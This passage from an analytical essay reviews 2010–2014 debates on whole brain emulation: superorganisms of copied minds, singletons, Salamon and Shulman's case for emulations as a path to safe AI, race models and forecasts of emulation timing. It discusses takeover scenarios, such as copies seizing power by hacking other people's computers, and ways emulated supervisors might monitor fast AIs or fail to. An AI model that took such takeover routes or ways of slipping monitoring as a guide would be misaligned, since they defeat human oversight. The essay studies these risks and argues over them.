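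Members of a superorganism judge the same attack by its effect on the group. The group already deletes and replaces members every day, and after the war it can use captured resources to build new computers and fill them with copies. If its population can double every four weeks, a group reduced to a tenth of its former size would recover in about 13 weeks, or 3.3 doublings, and would have permanently removed a rival. Deterrence that would restrain the first country may therefore not restrain the second.

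The example assumes a lot. A strike that killed 90 per cent of a population of emulations would have to destroy most of the computers running them, and probably the power stations and chip factories too, so recovery might take much longer than 13 weeks. The attacker would also have to be certain of destroying the enemy completely. Human leaders have often accepted enormous casualties among other people, so deterrence depends on whether the people giving the orders expect to die.

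But part of the danger would remain even if superorganisms never formed. A selfish emulation who keeps a backup in a safe place, and regards it as herself, would lose only a few days of memory if she died in the war. She could therefore find the attack acceptable without loving her copies.

### One risk rises and another may fall

Shulman concluded that superorganisms raise the first of Bostrom's two risks, a takeover by an emulation with bad values, and lower the second, unrestrained competition. They do both by making it easier to form a singleton, a power without rivals.

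A ruler with one tested, loyal emulation could copy it billions of times to staff an army, a civil service and a police force, and could replace each copy before its opinions changed. There could be as many of these officials as there are other residents. They might prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal constitution, or keep a totalitarian government in power forever. Rival superorganisms could also merge into a singleton by treaty and use joint teams of copies as inspectors.

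Groups of copies would have a strong motive to end the competition between them. While it lasts, any group that falls behind may be unable to pay for its hardware, so each has to adopt changes that raise output even if they carry some risk of insanity or altered values. In space, competing colonists might use nearly all the resources they reach to travel faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

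In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom had suggested that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within itself as a safeguard. A bad one would have no reason to, so much depends on whose values the singleton starts with. Shulman did not say which of the two risks changes more, and it can't be inferred from his argument. The benefit also comes only once a singleton forms. Until then, superorganisms make competition fiercer, since they are the groups best able to experiment on themselves. Shulman warned that their values might already be quite inhuman by the time they united. He advised choosing, testing and bringing up the first emulations with great care, so that whatever developed from them would keep some human values.

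### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson wrote that the Singularity Institute's obsession with "making a god to rule us all (well)" had distracted Shulman from real emulation life. The economics in the rest of the post bears on whether Shulman's argument is sound, but this remark does not.

Hanson did not dispute the premise that copying workers and deleting them after a short time is profitable. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. He told MIT IDE, in *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, that most emulations would descend from the best few hundred humans and last a few hours before they ended or retired.

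Hanson disagreed about what it takes to get the profit, arguing that it would come mostly through property, contracts and trade. An emulation can agree before its creation that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. This selects for people who accept such terms calmly, a much weaker requirement than devotion to a group. Emulations will need property rights anyway, to stop the copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. Once those rights exist, applying them among copies of the same person takes little extra effort.

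This is a good answer to the claim that only superorganisms can use disposable labour, but a weaker one to the claim that they would win the market. If everyone lives at subsistence, and contracts capture 95 per cent of the gain while devotion captures all of it, the remaining 5 per cent still determines who can pay the rent. Hanson's argument therefore needs devotion to have drawbacks that cancel its advantage. He suggested that evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing them further towards selflessness would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. That may be true, but neither man had evidence about the size of the effect, and even a small net advantage for either side would decide the outcome.

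Hanson's second objection is that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow. The parts of one brain have more closely matched values than the members of a family or a species, and members of a team have more in common than members of a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change as they do. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination, because people who want the same thing can still fail to act together. So even if emulations make sharing values easier, Hanson expected somewhat larger organisations, and saw no reason to expect one that spans the world.

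The historical pattern comes from groups whose members all differ and cannot be reset. A million soldiers would each have to be tested for loyalty, but a million copies of one tested soldier, replaced every evening, would need far less checking. Wei Dai (2019) makes the corresponding argument for AI in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Companies stop growing partly because their members want different things and have to monitor, bargain with and signal to one another. If every worker were a copy of an AI loyal to the chief executive, Dai argues, nearly all the costs of clashing values would vanish, and a country might put its whole economy under one such system. The argument doesn't address Hanson's point that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly.

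Resetting workers also has a drawback, and Hanson's reply is strongest on this point. Copies that live for an hour don't learn. If they live long enough to become good at different jobs, there may be no way to merge what they know into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. A superorganism could train separate branches of the same lineage as lawyers and accountants and then freeze each one, but it would still be limited to one person's talents and would have to recheck every branch's loyalty after training. In a note added to the post, Hanson accepted that all the workers in some range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained emulation and would coordinate a little better as a result. He saw no reason for this to continue at larger scales.

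The difficulty of merging copies may be specific to brains. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes companies in which millions of AI copies pool everything they have learned. If that becomes possible, de novo AI will fit Shulman's argument better than emulations do. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) still expect many minds. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they draw on earlier evolutionary transitions and call the picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". Shulman also appealed to such transitions, but they don't clearly favour either side, because the cells that formed the first animals lost most of their independence.

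The step from productive firms to a world government is the weakest part of Shulman's case, and Hanson was right to reject it on economic grounds. The argument about force is stronger. Guards, censors and inspectors do narrow work that requires reliability more than inventiveness, so frequent resets would do little harm to their work. A government could staff its police with copies of one loyal mind and buy everything else from specialists under ordinary contracts. That would be enough to produce both of Shulman's effects on risk, even if the rest of the economy worked as Hanson expected.

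### The familiar person in the machine

The hope that emulation would be safer than AI depends on a copy of a kind and sensible woman behaving as she would. Each copy in a superorganism may be as kind as she was, yet the group treats the loss of nine-tenths of its members as a temporary setback. An outsider who knows her well can therefore predict little about how the group will act in a crisis.

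The copies may not belong to their template's group. Bryan Caplan, commenting on *The Age of Em* in *Hanson's Predictions*, doubts that robot-like emulations would form clans, because they would be part of their human owners' teams. The testing and resetting would then serve the owner's aims. The template's kindness would matter only as far as the owner wanted it, and an owner with bad intentions could look for a different template or train this one until she complied.

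Resetting a copy preserves the original person better than ordinary life does, because a copy that always wakes on the same morning never grows bitter or changes her politics. The training and software experiments Shulman describes can gradually change her. After many generations of altering copies and keeping the most productive, the template might have the lawyer's name and memories but very little of her character.

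## Salamon and Shulman's 2011 case for emulations as a platform for building safe AI

In his 2010 paper, Shulman left open whether emulations would make the world safer on balance. A year later, he and Anna Salamon gave a qualified yes for one use of emulations, in which copied researchers would work out how to build safe AI. Salamon presented their case at AGI-11, the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, and Shulman joined the panel discussion. MIRI (2014) later released the talk's video, slides and transcript, crediting both of them.

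The abstract of the talk *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon 2011) opens with an informal poll from a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. The vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the wording of the question, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample. They may also have heard Sandberg say at the same Summit that people have so much experience dealing with intelligent beings that they know roughly what to do with emulations. The poll is good evidence of what this small community thought in 2009, but very little evidence that emulation would actually be a safer route.

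### A stage that cannot last

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon divided possible futures into stable and unstable ones. She listed four stable states: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. The present is unstable because it will eventually turn into one of these four, and a world with emulations would also be unstable. The useful question is therefore whether passing through emulation makes a good stable state more likely.

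The talk gave no probabilities, but the comparison is easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance of a good outcome if people go straight from the present to AI. Let *q* be the chance of getting through the emulation stage without a permanent disaster, and *r* the chance that the AI built afterwards turns out well. Emulation first is the better route only if

*q* × *r* > *p*

If *q* is 0.8, emulations have to improve the odds with AI by a quarter just to break even.

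If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so the emulation stage will end in AGI unless all such research stops for good, which can't be expected. Emulations might also change themselves. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that a change in one place causes trouble in another. That makes deliberate redesign hard, but engineers could still improve emulations by trial and error, as in Shulman's 2010 paper.

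Salamon conceded that the emulation stage could go wrong in several ways. Copies of a single person might take over, through economic competition or by hacking other people's computers, and then use that hardware to invent something even more powerful. Competition might erode human values, as Bostrom had argued in 2004. A tyrant could save people's minds at a convenient moment and restore them whenever their goals began to drift. And anyone who tried to make emulations smarter by editing their brains might soon have minds that were no longer human in any useful sense.

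Most of these dangers come from the same capabilities as the benefits. The technology that lets an institute restart a conscientious researcher every morning would work just as well for an obedient secret policeman. Salamon still thought emulation probably improved the odds of a good outcome.

### Preparing for minds that people already know

Because emulations would be copies of human beings, people could do much of the preparation years ahead, whereas nobody can study the character of an AI that hasn't been designed yet. Salamon proposed choosing in advance whom to scan and using mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which people who pursue their own interests also do what the designer wants. For example, an emulated researcher could earn a reward for every serious flaw she found in a colleague's plan for an AI.

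The talk also included a drawing of the Panopticon, the prison plan that the philosopher Michel Foucault made into a symbol of social control. An institution could repeatedly test and reset emulations, as Shulman had described, and give each one a carefully limited role. The resulting structure might be far more predictable than the individuals in it. Salamon called this "sort of a dystopic vision" and said that moral objections might prevent anyone from building it.

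Advance preparation would be especially valuable in a race. A team racing to build de novo AI is tempted to drop safety work that slows it down, and it can't do some of that work until it has a design. A team racing to emulate a brain has less to gain by skipping safety work, because any copy that works should have roughly the motives of the person scanned, and the rules for employing it can be prepared in advance. However, a hurried scan could still leave the copy with the equivalent of brain damage.

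All this assumes that the copy stays faithful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, notes that most emulation attempts so far keep synapse strengths fixed, so the model can't learn or form new memories. The rules by which real synapses change over hours and days depend on molecular machinery that sleep, stress, hormones and drugs affect. If a model gets those rules slightly wrong, the emulation may resemble the original person after years on a powerful drug, with a recognisable character but altered learning and emotions. According to the essay, it is quite possible that scanning someone would produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

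High speed would make it harder to catch a flaw that gradually changes an emulation's personality. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation lives about 2.7 years in a day, so a change that takes several years of its experience could happen over a weekend.

Psychologists also have no experience of people in her position, even if the copy is perfect. She has been copied and reset, and everyone she used to know now seems to stand almost still. She and her copies may have more power than any human has had. Human values have a poor record in some circumstances, as Salamon acknowledged with a slide of marching soldiers. If the first emulations are generic, as Schons expects, nobody will be able to choose a trustworthy candidate either.

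According to the 2026 essay, a human emulation might not be more trustworthy than an AI, because researchers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a person, and will have spent far more effort on training and testing it. This comparison is fair for a living person but less fair for an emulation, because the people running it could also read the state of every simulated neuron, though they might not understand what they read in either case. Even so, the emulation's advantage of having a known psychology has probably shrunk, since the alternative in 2011 was an AI that nobody could describe, whereas by 2026 people had used language models trained on human writing for years.

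Salamon suggested that emulations might be wiser about risk for other reasons. They could live indefinitely, so they would have more to lose and might take a longer view. Having been through one enormous technological change, they might also take the next one more seriously. These guesses are plausible, but selection may favor less cautious people. If the first scans are destructive, the first emulations will be copies of people who agreed to have their brains sliced up, which few cautious people would do.

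### Supervisors who can keep up

Human supervisors would have trouble monitoring a fast AI. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, it does almost 17 minutes of human thinking every second. An emulation running at the same speed could follow it in real time, and copies of the emulation could watch many AIs at once. Salamon argued that this would make later, less humanlike generations of AGI easier to monitor.

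This would work best if the next generation consisted of edited emulations. Testing whether an edited brain is smarter requires giving it hard problems and enough time to solve them, so supervisors running at the same speed would have months or years of their own time between generations. An AI that rewrites its own program may not need such long trials, in which case supervisors would have much less warning.

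Supervisors also need to understand what the AI is doing, not just keep pace with it. A chess beginner can study a grandmaster's move for as long as she likes and still not see its purpose. If the AI is much cleverer than its supervisors, extra speed and extra copies give them more chances to notice something odd, but don't guarantee that they will.

A more recent objection is that emulations would be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 graphics chips, or their equivalent, which cost about $40,000 an hour to rent. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, so a company that spent as much on emulated supervisors as on AIs would have one supervisor for every couple of thousand AIs. The mechanism requires emulations to be cheap compared with the AIs they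 supervise, and nothing about current hardware suggests that they would be.

### Thinking time in place of brute force

There are roughly two ways to build an AI. Researchers can develop a theory of intelligence and build a machine from it, or they can use enormous computing power to search through designs until one works. The second method requires less understanding, so the people who succeed with it are less likely to know what goals their machine has. Yudkowsky joked about this with his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

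The joke would not apply to emulations, because they run on computers themselves. Faster chips would speed up the researchers too, so their computers would seem no faster to them. At a thousandfold speed-up, 18 months of hardware progress would take 1,500 years of an emulation's own time. Salamon described the effect as more researcher thinking per unit of computing power, which would give emulated researchers good reason to rely on theory.

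This argument is ingenious, but it depends on the emulations' speed more than it seems to. Emulated workers would make computers as well as think about AI, and Hanson expects their economy to double every month or faster. If the stock of computers also doubled every month, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would still experience 83 years between doublings, which is plenty of time for theory. An emulation running at five times human speed would experience only five months, and computing power would grow faster relative to its thinking than it does for researchers today. Running more copies could make up some of the difference, but it wouldn't help where each step of a theory depends on the one before.

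Scarce computing power doesn't guarantee careful theory. Researchers with centuries to work might write a huge program by hand and understand its goals no better than if they had found it by search. Or they might develop a deep theory of intelligence but neglect the question of what goals an intelligent machine should have.

The argument also applies only to researchers who have become emulations. Their rivals could use the same computers to build AI by brute force. A world that could run people at a thousand times human speed would have ample hardware for this, and Yudkowsky had already argued in a 2008 chapter that even a society able to run one brain would have far more computing power than AI requires. Emulated researchers who chose theory over brute force would therefore still need some way to make everyone else wait.

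### How a four-year lead becomes four thousand

A lead over the competition might provide the wait. Salamon gave the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. Suppose that the leader in some future race gets emulation four years early and has enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed. Then

4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

of thought for each researcher, before any rival has emulations at all. The leader could spend that time designing careful safety measures. A month's lead would still be worth 83 years.

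Running one emulation at level 4 of the 2008 Roadmap, which tracks individual neurons, takes about 10¹⁹ operations per second at human speed, once the Roadmap's slip is corrected. A team of 100 researchers at a thousandfold speed-up therefore needs

100 × 1,000 × 10¹⁹ = 10²⁴ operations per second.

At level 5, which tracks the electrical state of each part of a neuron, it needs 10²⁷. The memory required doesn't increase with speed, so about a million terabytes would be enough at either level.

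If supercomputer prices follow the Roadmap's trend, a billion dollars would buy the processing for the level 4 team in about 2029 and for the level 5 team in about 2041. The trend for ordinary computers, which has been more accurate so far, gives dates of about 2062 and 2081.

An H100 chip does about 67 trillion operations per second on this kind of work, so the level 4 team would need 15 billion of them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses a forecast that the world's total stock of AI computing will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. The essay also describes shortcuts, such as updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, that might cut the work by a factor of between 14 and 47. The team would still need roughly 8 to 27 times that stock.

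Adding more chips might not be enough, because chips take time to communicate. The simulation has to update every neuron once per 100 microseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At a thousand times human speed, they have only 0.1 microseconds for each step, but a single message across the network and back takes about one microsecond. With 20,000 chips, the calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds per step, which is too slow for even ten times human speed, where each step can last only 10 microseconds. The essay puts the practical limit at about five times human speed.

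At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead gives each researcher 20 subjective years. The limit applies to clusters of general-purpose graphics chips, and hardware built specially for emulation might be much faster. But Salamon made clear that the factor of a thousand was an assumption about future computers, and the theory of emulation doesn't guarantee it.

The leader could run 100,000 copies at human speed instead. They would need the same processing power as 100 fast researchers and a thousand times as much memory, but no breakthrough in communication between chips. Either team would do 400,000 researcher-years of work in four years. However, in the larger team no single line of thought could last longer than four years, and some problems can't be divided among many researchers.

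Hanson raises a different difficulty in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a blog post written to defend his book *The Age of Em*. He argues that doubling the number of researchers, or their speed, produces much less than double the useful innovation, because much innovation happens outside formal research and fields depend on progress in one another. He writes that, where people have measured it, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. If the same rule applied to speed, a thousandfold speed-up would give about 32 times the progress, and a four-year lead would be worth about 126 years of ordinary work.

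Taking the square root is probably too pessimistic for theoretical work. It makes sense for crowds, whose members duplicate one another's efforts, but one researcher thinking for a thousand years can build on everything she has already found. The square root may be about right, or even generous, for work that needs physical experiments. In the same post, he predicts that AI built by the usual methods will take centuries. That forecast now looks very wrong, but his point about research doesn't depend on it.

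The leader must also know that it is ahead. A government that thinks its rival may be four weeks behind will not start a research programme lasting four subjective millennia, even if the real gap is four years. Because a finished emulation is a file, somebody could also end the lead by stealing a copy.

### Does everyone get the extra time?

In a 2012 discussion with Wei Dai on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the site, objected that emulation would also give more time to the people building unsafe AI. Nesov and Dai had both worked on the theory behind Friendly AI. Nesov accepted that a group in control of emulation could spend thousands of years on the problem, while people without it had perhaps 50 to 80 years left. But he thought that in any given period someone was much more likely to complete an unsafe AI than a safe one. He thought emulation would bring both forward,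 and he saw no reason for it to change that ratio.

A simple model makes his point precise. Suppose that in each year safe AI has a chance *a* of being finished and unsafe AI has a chance *b*, both small. The chance that the safe one comes first is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If emulation makes everyone's research *s* times as fast, the chance becomes *sa* / (*sa* + *sb*), and the *s* cancels.

Made-up values of one in a thousand for *a* and one in fifty for *b* illustrate the effect of a lead. In this example, only the safe team uses emulations for four years, after which everybody has them.

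| Safe team's research speed during the four years | Chance that safe AI comes first |
|---|---|
| No advantage | 5% |
| 5 times (the limit with current chips) | 6% |
| 32 times (Hanson's square root applied to a thousandfold speed-up) | 15% |
| 1,000 times | 96% |

In this model, extra time has no value if everyone gets it, but extra time for one careful group may be worth almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how fast that group can do research.

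Nesov thought a careful group was unlikely to get that head start, because beating everyone else to emulation would be no easier than solving the problem of Friendly AI beforehand. Wei Dai replied that the emulation race was easier. Friendly AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, so without emulation its builders need a large advantage in people and computers to finish first. In a race for emulation, both sides are trying to build the same thing, so the careful side may need to win by only a small margin.

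The model supports Wei Dai on this point. At a thousandfold speed-up, even a one-year lead gives the safe team a 64 per cent chance of success. If a reckless group leads instead, safe AI has practically no chance. Without emulation, the careful side's chance is about 5 per cent, so emulation helps whenever the probability that the leader is careful is higher than that. Nesov could reply, as he more or less did, that a small group of theorists is unlikely to get more resources than all the other AI projects combined, and that much may already have gone wrong before the race for emulation begins.

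Wei Dai's second reply didn't require a safety group to win. He argued that whoever dominated emulation would already have great power and no strong reason to rush into building AGI. The winners could spend a few hundred years of their own time thinking the situation over, and might then decide that Friendly AI was the best way forward. Nesov answered that they would have no strong reason to rush "but natural stupidity". He concluded that theorists should develop the subject enough beforehand to make deliberate delay respectable.

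This second reply seems stronger, since governments and large companies are more likely to win such a race than a research institute. But it is hard to reconcile with Salamon's arms race. A leader has time to reflect only if its rivals can't build AI by some other method in the meantime, so it would have to be far ahead in AI as well as in emulation, or able to stop them. Shulman's singleton could stop them, but it would carry the risks of any power without rivals.

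Wei Dai and Nesov also drew opposite conclusions about their own work. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because he thought it might help the builders of unsafe AI as much as anyone. He preferred to wait for emulation or another way of raising intelligence, unless it became clear that de novo AI was much easier. Nesov thought that if everyone stopped developing the theory of Friendly AI, humanity would lose automatically. He argued that if AI is easy, it will arrive before emulation does, and only early work can help. If AI is hard, he thought, Friendly AI is hard too, and people will probably have to rely on the time that emulation provides.

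### Whether emulation can come first

Salamon said she was most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. She considered hardware hard to influence, and imaging was already becoming automated. She thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, and that more research funding could speed it up.

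That guess has held up fairly well, since researchers still can't reliably infer what a synapse does from a picture of it. Funding can help with this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrodes in living brains can now record several thousand neurons at a time, up from a few hundred when the Roadmap appeared, though that is still a tiny part of any mammal's brain.

Salamon also mentioned that people might first build a limited AGI that they could partly control, use it to develop emulation, and let the emulations design the more powerful AI. She left the details to the pair's other talk at the conference, which MIRI lists as *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. By 2026, AGI before emulation had come to seem the more likely order. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even with AGI to help, the physical work of preparing tissue,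 scanning it and testing the method on mice would take at least six months, and probably over a year. Everyone would have to refrain from improving AI during that time, which is unlikely without a global moratorium, according to the essay.

The most awkward problem with speeding up emulation was that advances in hardware, imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. Salamon did not know whether they would speed up emulation or brain-like AI more, or by how much, and she ended by asking again whether emulation was safer. She recommended only that somebody investigate whether to accelerate it.

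## Which would come first? Polls and forecasts from 2009 to 2014

Salamon's question of whether to speed up emulation matters only if emulation can arrive before other kinds of advanced AI. If it can't, extra money for brain research would bring none of the benefits that she and Shulman described. Between 2009 and 2014, people at both institutes used a forecasting website, conference polls and a computer model to try to estimate how likely emulation was to come first.

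### A website for combining guesses

Most of the work on the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a web application for forecasting AI, took place in the summer of 2008, and the institute announced its release in December 2009. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) argued that futurists usually tell a single story about what will happen, and that people become too confident in stories they can easily picture. Users therefore had to give a probability curve for each answer. Someone who thought 2040 was the most likely date for some advance also had to decide how likely 2025 and 2065 were. Many users found that their own answers gave a probability of less than 50% to the future they had considered the main one.

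Users of The Uncertain Future gave separate answers for two kinds of human-level AI, "neuromorphic" and "non-neuromorphic". The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* define neuromorphic AI as a software model of the human brain that is detailed enough to duplicate its general intelligence. Its makers need not understand how it works. This is close to an emulation, though it need not copy any particular person. Non-neuromorphic AI would be based on a theory of intelligence instead of data about the brain.

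For brain copying, the site calculated a date from several ingredients. Its *A5 Math* page gives the probability that someone has succeeded by year *t* as a product:

*E*(*t*) = *p* × *H*(*t*) × *K*(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that AI is possible, *H*(*t*) is the probability that the best-funded project can afford enough hardware by year *t*, and *K*(*t*) is the probability that neuroscientists know enough by then. A project can afford enough hardware once its budget multiplied by the computing power per dollar exceeds what the model brain needs. A user who put the three probabilities for 2040 at 90, 80 and 50 per cent would get a 36 per cent chance of a copied brain by that year.

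For the other kind of AI, users simply gave a curve for the date, *D*(*t*). The site treated the two as independent, so the chance that at least one exists by year *t* is

1 − (1 − *E*(*t*)) × (1 − *D*(*t*))

The assumption of independence is doubtful, as the site's makers admitted for the requirements of brain copying. If a brain model has to reproduce every neuron, it needs both more hardware and better neuroscience, so the two obstacles grow together. A discovery about the brain might also help both kinds of AI. Users could change the numbers in the site's model but not its structure.

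Beside each question, users could read published opinions and load a curve based on each. The best-known argument against emulation was that building AI from a theory of intelligence should be easier than copying all the complexity of a brain, just as building an aeroplane was easier than building an artificial bird. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who had turned to brain theory, similarly expected people to use the general principles of the neocortex before they could copy its details.

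The opposing argument was that nobody had a theory of intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought human-level AI required fundamental conceptual advances, which might take five years or 500. Copying a brain didn't require those advances, and work on it seemed to be making progress. In 2007 a group from IBM and the University of Nevada had run a crude model of half a mouse brain, with eight million neurons, at a tenth of natural speed. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, thought he might model a whole human brain within ten years. But the neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that the brain also computes through genes and hormones, at scales that a map of neurons would miss.

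The site's combined graph showed when either kind of AI would arrive, rather than which would come first, but the same inputs can answer the second question. The curves for dates were lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the number of years since 1950 followed a bell curve. Let *m* be the mean of that logarithm and *s* its standard deviation, with subscripts for emulation and de novo AI. If hardware is no obstacle, the chance that emulation comes first is

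Φ((*m*_D − *m*_E) / √(*s*_D² + *s*_E²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The site turned a prediction by the futurist Ray Kurzweil into a narrow curve centred on 2029 for brain copying, and one by Bostrom into a wide curve centred on 2050 for the other kind of AI. With these two curves, emulation has a 69 per cent chance of coming first. If the user keeps Bostrom's curve but replaces Kurzweil's with the one for Rose, centred on 2266, the chance falls to 1 per cent. The tool was useful for finding out where two people disagreed, but it couldn't tell them which of two neuroscientific guesses to believe.

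### What people at the conferences expected

In March 2009 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and two co-authors surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, an earlier meeting of the conference where Salamon spoke. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported that no specific technical approach had strong support from more than a few participants, and that most wanted to combine many approaches.

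The Future of Humanity Institute polled its own conference on machine intelligence on 16 January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41 per cent. One question concerned the first machine able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Participants circled the option that best described how similar it would be to a human brain, and 32 of them answered:

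| Option | Answers |
|---|---|
| Extremely close to biology (whole brain emulation) | 8 |
| Substantially inspired by biology | 12 |
| Completely artificial, related to a brain as a plane is to a bird | 12 |

Sandberg and Bostrom noted that this result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. If all three options were equally popular in a large population, a random sample of 32 would be at least this uneven about six times in ten. Even if the participants had been a random sample, the share of the wider population choosing emulation could plausibly have been anything from 13 to 42 per cent.

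Each person chose only the most likely option, so the eight votes do not amount to a 25 per cent probability of emulation coming first. Someone who gave emulation a 30 per cent chance and someone who gave it none might both have circled "completely artificial". Still, three-quarters of those who answered expected something other than an emulation, including twelve who expected the brain-inspired AI that Salamon worried emulation research might speed up. Participants in a smaller workshop that October did give probabilities.

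Emulation had more influence on their answers to another question, which asked for a milestone that would signal human-level AI within five years. Of the 24 answers that Sandberg and Bostrom list, eight mention emulating a brain, usually that of a mouse, dog, monkey or other mammal. Only a few involve language, such as winning a formal debate or passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

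On the form, participants also estimated the chance that IBM's Watson program would beat the two greatest human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in a match held within weeks. The median estimate was 64.5 per cent, and Watson won. One result is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, but it doesn't suggest that the participants were too optimistic about AI that works with language.

The median participant gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* points out that people who attend such a conference probably expect human-level AI sooner than equally expert people who don't. The same selection probably affects views about emulation, since the hosts had published the Roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that some participants had come in groups that presumably shared opinions. They found no significant difference between professions,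 but with six philosophers and eight AI researchers, they could have detected only a very large one.

A later survey gives an idea of how much the choice of respondents matters. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human jobs. Respondents could choose several. Of the 170 respondents, 29 per cent chose emulation. The share was 46 per cent among those who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford, while none of the 29 who replied from among the 100 most-cited AI authors chose it. If each of those 29 had had a 29 per cent chance of choosing emulation, the chance that none would choose it would be about one in 20,000.

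The most-cited authors were not neutral either, because they had made their careers in other approaches and probably few of them knew much about brain scanning. But enthusiasm for emulation was 46 per cent in one group and zero in another, so it depended heavily on who was asked. The small polls of 2009 and 2011 recorded what one community believed.

People with better credentials might not have predicted any better. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, from a database compiled by two Singularity Institute researchers. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Predictors had some tendency to put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing.

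### Sandberg's 100,000 futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to forecast emulation from the developments it depends on. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg's model has much the same structure as the brain-copying half of The Uncertain Future, but adds scanning.

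Each run starts by picking the level of detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power required. The picks centre on the electrical models that the Roadmap's participants had favoured and vary by about one level. The program then picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Next, it fits a curve to a random resample of historical computer prices. The curve eventually flattens, because physics limits how cheap computing can get. Finally, the program finds the first year in which the budget buys enough computing power.

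The program also picks a year within the next 30 for the start of serious work on scanning. Scanning takes about ten years from then, with a standard deviation of ten. Learning to turn a scan into a working model starts in the same year but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg thought this was the hardest part to estimate. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

*T* = max(*T*_hardware, *T*_scanning, *T*_neuroscience)

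Suppose that in one run, work starts in 2030, scanning succeeds in 2042, neuroscientists can interpret the scans by 2055, and the hardware becomes affordable in 2061. In that run, emulation arrives in 2061, with hardware as the bottleneck.

Across 100,000 runs, the median date for emulation was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Hardware was usually the last requirement to be met. These dates exclude the fifth of runs in which computing power levelled off before anyone could afford an emulation. With those runs included, the model's probability of emulation by 2064 was about 40 per cent. The model was also built on the assumption that the problem of interpreting scans can be solved.

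Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of prices, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and with a curve that grows exponentially forever.

| Computer prices | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs in which hardware never suffices | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, growth flattens | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Nordhaus data, growth flattens | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
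| Growth never flattens | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually hardware |

The last row puts emulation later, even though it assumes unlimited growth. The hardware always arrives eventually, but it takes longer because an exponential curve that fits the whole history of computing rises more slowly than computing had risen since 2000.

Sandberg wrote that the alternatives did not change his conclusions drastically, which is true of his broad conclusion that emulation could go from negligible to important within a few decades. But the date moves by half a century, and the bottleneck changes with the price data. The bottleneck matters for safety because, as the Roadmap had noted, people get less warning if neuroscience comes last. Computers may also be very cheap by then. In the top quarter of the model's outcomes, a million dollars bought at least several billion emulations. Sandberg questioned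 how seriously to take such extremes and said that the model mostly combined his own guesses.

Sandberg's model forecasts only emulation, so it doesn't show which technology would come first. But it can be roughly compared with the 2011 poll, whose median participant gave human-level AI of any kind a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Fewer than a fifth of the model's runs had produced an emulation by then. If both figures were right, emulation could account for less than two-fifths of that 50 per cent chance.

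### What had happened by late 2026

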